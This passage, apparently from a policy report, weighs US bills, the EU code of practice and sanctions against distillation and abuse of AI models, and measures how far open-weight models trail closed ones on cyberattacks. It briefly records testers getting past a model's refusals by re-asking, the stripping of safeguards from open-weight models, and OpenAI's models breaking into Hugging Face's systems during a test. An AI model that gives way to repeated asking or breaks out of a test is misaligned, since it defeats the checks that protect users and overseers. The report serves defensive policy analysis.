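The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in the House in October 2026, would order NIST to do much of what IAPS suggests. Johnson reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, NIST would have to start consulting companies within 180 days and publish its standards within a year of establishing them, but would have no deadline for establishing them. The bill counts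 any business that offers or sells AI systems as a stakeholder, so routers probably qualify.

#### H.R. 8283

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, would have the State and Commerce departments publish a list of foreign copyists, share best practices with industry, and consider export controls and sanctions, according to PolicySoup's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill could punish copyists, but it would not require American providers to adopt any particular defence.

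The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Neither chamber appears to have passed it since, and Hansen was still urging Congress to do so in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

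The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes critics' concern that the bill's definition of an attack relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which differ between companies and change often. They want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone on the list, so that it doesn't just repeat AI companies' accusations. Both changes seem sensible, because the companies supplying the evidence compete with those they accuse.

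#### The frontier-AI bills and the EU code

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress at the start of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who would test the models and whether developers would need approval.

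An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that disobeyed could have faced civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

These bills would mostly miss the weakly defended providers that worry IAPS. They regulate the developers of the most capable models, but an attacker may prefer an older model or a carelessly run router. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original FRONTIER Act would have placed the lightest duties on companies that only use other companies' AI tools. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, which fits cases where an agent breaks out of a test better than cases where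 a criminal tricks a model into helping.

The White House may act sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could test defences against abuse if their instructions cover it.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks, and the code's examples include filtering requests and answers and limiting access to vetted users. They also agree to monitor their most capable models after release and protect them from theft. The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the code places no duties on routers, and its security rules mainly concern theft of the model itself rather than copying through ordinary accounts.

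| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Whom they bind | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS framework | NIST | Nobody directly | None proposed | Think-tank proposal |
| CNAS best practices | CAISI, with industry | Nobody directly | None proposed | Think-tank proposal |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST, with industry | Nobody directly | None, the standards are voluntary | In a House committee |
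| H.R. 8283 | Congress | Federal agencies | Public list, export controls and sanctions against copyists | Approved by committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Congress and a new regulator | Developers of advanced models | Independent assessors, power to block models | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Congress and a new regulator | Developers of advanced models | Approval required before release | Proposed |
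| SAFE AI Act | Congress and a new regulator | Developers of advanced models | Government testers, power to block models, liability | Discussion draft |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Developers that sign | The EU's AI Office, under the AI Act | In use |

None of these proposals would set a mandatory baseline for the whole industry, because the mandatory ones focus on a few large developers and the ones that cover small providers and routers are voluntary.

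### What the defences would cost

A baseline would take a larger share of small providers' revenue. If the staff and software for it cost $500,000 a year regardless of a provider's size, a provider with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, and one with $5 million would spend 10%. Exempting small providers altogether would let attackers know which providers to target. A better rule would require every provider to have the cheap items, such as a contact and rate limits, and add the expensive ones as a provider's traffic grows.

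Verification also takes away anonymity. A journalist in an authoritarian country may have good reason not to give a name. If a provider stores identity documents alongside prompts, one data breach can expose both. The provider could reduce this risk by verifying only customers who want heavy use or dangerous capabilities, and by letting an outside company confirm their identity without passing on the documents.

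It is hard to set a threshold for heavy use because volume alone doesn't separate accounts used to copy a model from those of legitimate customers. The three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer working with an AI agent can reach in a few days.

Researchers would have similar trouble. Academics commonly distil commercial models, and Toner told the Senate in April that people largely regard this as legitimate if the result doesn't compete with the original. Benchmarking looks even more suspicious, because testers send thousands of standard questions as soon as a new model comes out, much as MiniMax did when it was copying Claude.

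In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado warns that careless rules could criminalise standard academic benchmarking. They could also stop American developers from distilling while foreign ones continue. Registered research accounts would help, but developers shouldn't decide alone who gets one, since they could then keep out critics who want to test their models. An independent body could approve researchers, and the rules could treat a false identity as much stronger evidence of abuse than a large number of prompts.

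Toner warned more broadly that policies aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good. They might make American products harder to use, or take staff away from detecting Chinese cyberattacks. This is a good reason to start with record keeping and a contact for warnings, which help against nearly every kind of abuse, rather than rate limits, which mainly help against copying.

Strict checks may also drive honest customers to open-weight models, which they can download without showing anyone an identity document.

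### Models that no provider can monitor

Attackers can also download open-weight models and remove their safeguards, so they would still have this option even if every provider's defences were perfect. How much common minimum defences can achieve therefore depends on how capable those models are.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on cyberattacks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which involves a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the company attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

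Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Cost wouldn't stop many attackers either. At advertised prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Other measurements give different lags, partly because they test different skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber skills to assess GLM-5.3 in October. Epoch AI also tracks general ability, and CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall abilities. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

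| Measurement | Skill | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

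Six months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for cyberattacks. The true lag could be longer, because the difference between public and private test results suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar questions than they would in new situations. AISI thought its own lag had narrowed from 6 to 10 months in 2025, but Barry's later figure does not show that it kept shrinking.

When the best models improve quickly, a model that is a few months behind can still be much less capable. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Moonshot AI's new model was well below the leading ones. The model turned software flaws into working attacks in 32.2% of attempts, compared with 76.2% for the best model, according to The Decoder.

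The cyber results don't show how far open-weight models trail in biology or chemistry, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other skills. This gap in the evidence is serious because a pathogen could do far more harm than most cyberattacks, and an attacker might need only a few answers.

Attackers can download the largest open-weight models but need expensive servers to run them. Many would therefore rent access from a cloud host, which a baseline could cover. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card catch up with the best ones within a year. Defences at the hosts could therefore extend the lag for an attacker without servers from about six months to nearly a year, but only until that attacker finds a host that doesn't take part.

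Governments could restrict the release of dangerous open-weight models, but the White House's voluntary reviews of leading models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Restrictions would also hurt defenders who use these models. The AI company Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test.

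### What a few months are worth

If open-weight models trail the best models by L months, blocking attackers from a new capability at every provider delays them by at most about L months. They would face a similar delay for each later capability, so successful defences would keep them roughly L months behind the best models permanently.

What that is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and defenders who can use the model fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every h months. When an equally capable open-weight model appears,

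share still vulnerable = 0.5^(L ÷ h).

| Time to fix half of the systems | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 63% | 50% |

For the fast defenders, a two-month delay halves the number of exposed systems. The slow defenders, which might include hospitals with old equipment, gain much less. The delay may help even less against pathogens, because vaccines and detection systems usually take years to develop.

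Defenders also have to deliver their repairs quickly. In its October 2026 research, Epoch AI examined Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with this model doesn't need to discover the flaw, because the published fix reveals it. Browser makers could shorten the wait between publishing a fix and installing it.

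Distillation may shorten the time open-weight developers take to catch up with American models. If they would need seven months on their own but only five with distillation, preventing it would give defenders two more months for every capability. George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, similarly argues that each month gained can be used to build safeguards.

The evidence for a large effect is thin. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reported that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Kimi K3's cyber skills were far below those of the best models. Fable's safeguards may have kept Moonshot from copying those skills, or the company may have had too little time, since Kimi K3 came out only weeks after Fable 5. IAPS also notes that training on a teacher model's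 answers doesn't always improve the student model.

Anthropic's new safeguards should make it easier to judge how much distillation matters. If it matters a lot, Chinese models trained after October 2026 should fall further behind, unless their developers got the same material from another company.

The three frontier-AI bills would not help much in the meantime. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If downloadable models lag the best closed ones by six months, attackers could by then download models as good as the best closed ones were a year after the law passed.

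### Providers outside any agreement

Some providers will never join an American baseline. US influence over them depends largely on whose model they offer. A foreign cloud host that sells Claude needs Anthropic's permission, so Anthropic can require customer checks in the contract, but a host in China that runs GLM-5.3 needs nothing from an American developer. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, and its rules for the most capable models cover open-weight ones. This gives the EU some influence over foreign developers, though those that don't need European customers can ignore the Act.

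Resellers need American models but don't ask permission. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. It also wants American providers to examine new resellers that share servers, staff or payment channels with a listed one. But the department doesn't treat answers from an AI model as a controlled export, so American companies might still be allowed to serve a listed reseller. CNAS would close this gap with a presidential emergency order and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress.

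Zhipu's case shows that the Entity List does little against distillation. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Zhipu was still copying Claude in the summer of 2026. A ban on serving Zhipu also wouldn't have helped Anthropic recognise the company behind a false name.

Financial sanctions could hurt resellers more. IAPS points to a 2022 law on stolen trade secrets that also covers anyone who gave significant support to the theft. To use it, the government would have to treat a model's answers as trade secrets, which is legally doubtful. An emergency order would avoid that problem and could freeze the assets of the people who run reselling networks. Resellers that pay for American models with bank cards also depend on a financial system that US sanctions affect.

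However, Just Security reports that listed Chinese technology companies have adapted by setting up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Resellers also find customers on Taobao and Xianyu, which belong to Alibaba, one of the companies accused of copying Claude. Maldonado fears that sanctions would become another business expense, as account bans already are for CloseAI.

China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Just Security therefore recommends raising the pressure in stages and telling the companies what they must do to have it lifted. Starting with resellers would be less risky than immediately freezing the assets of DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, and it would make access harder for every copyist who relies on resellers. The United States would need help from the places that host the resellers' servers. Singapore may be willing to help, but Hong Kong probably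 won't.
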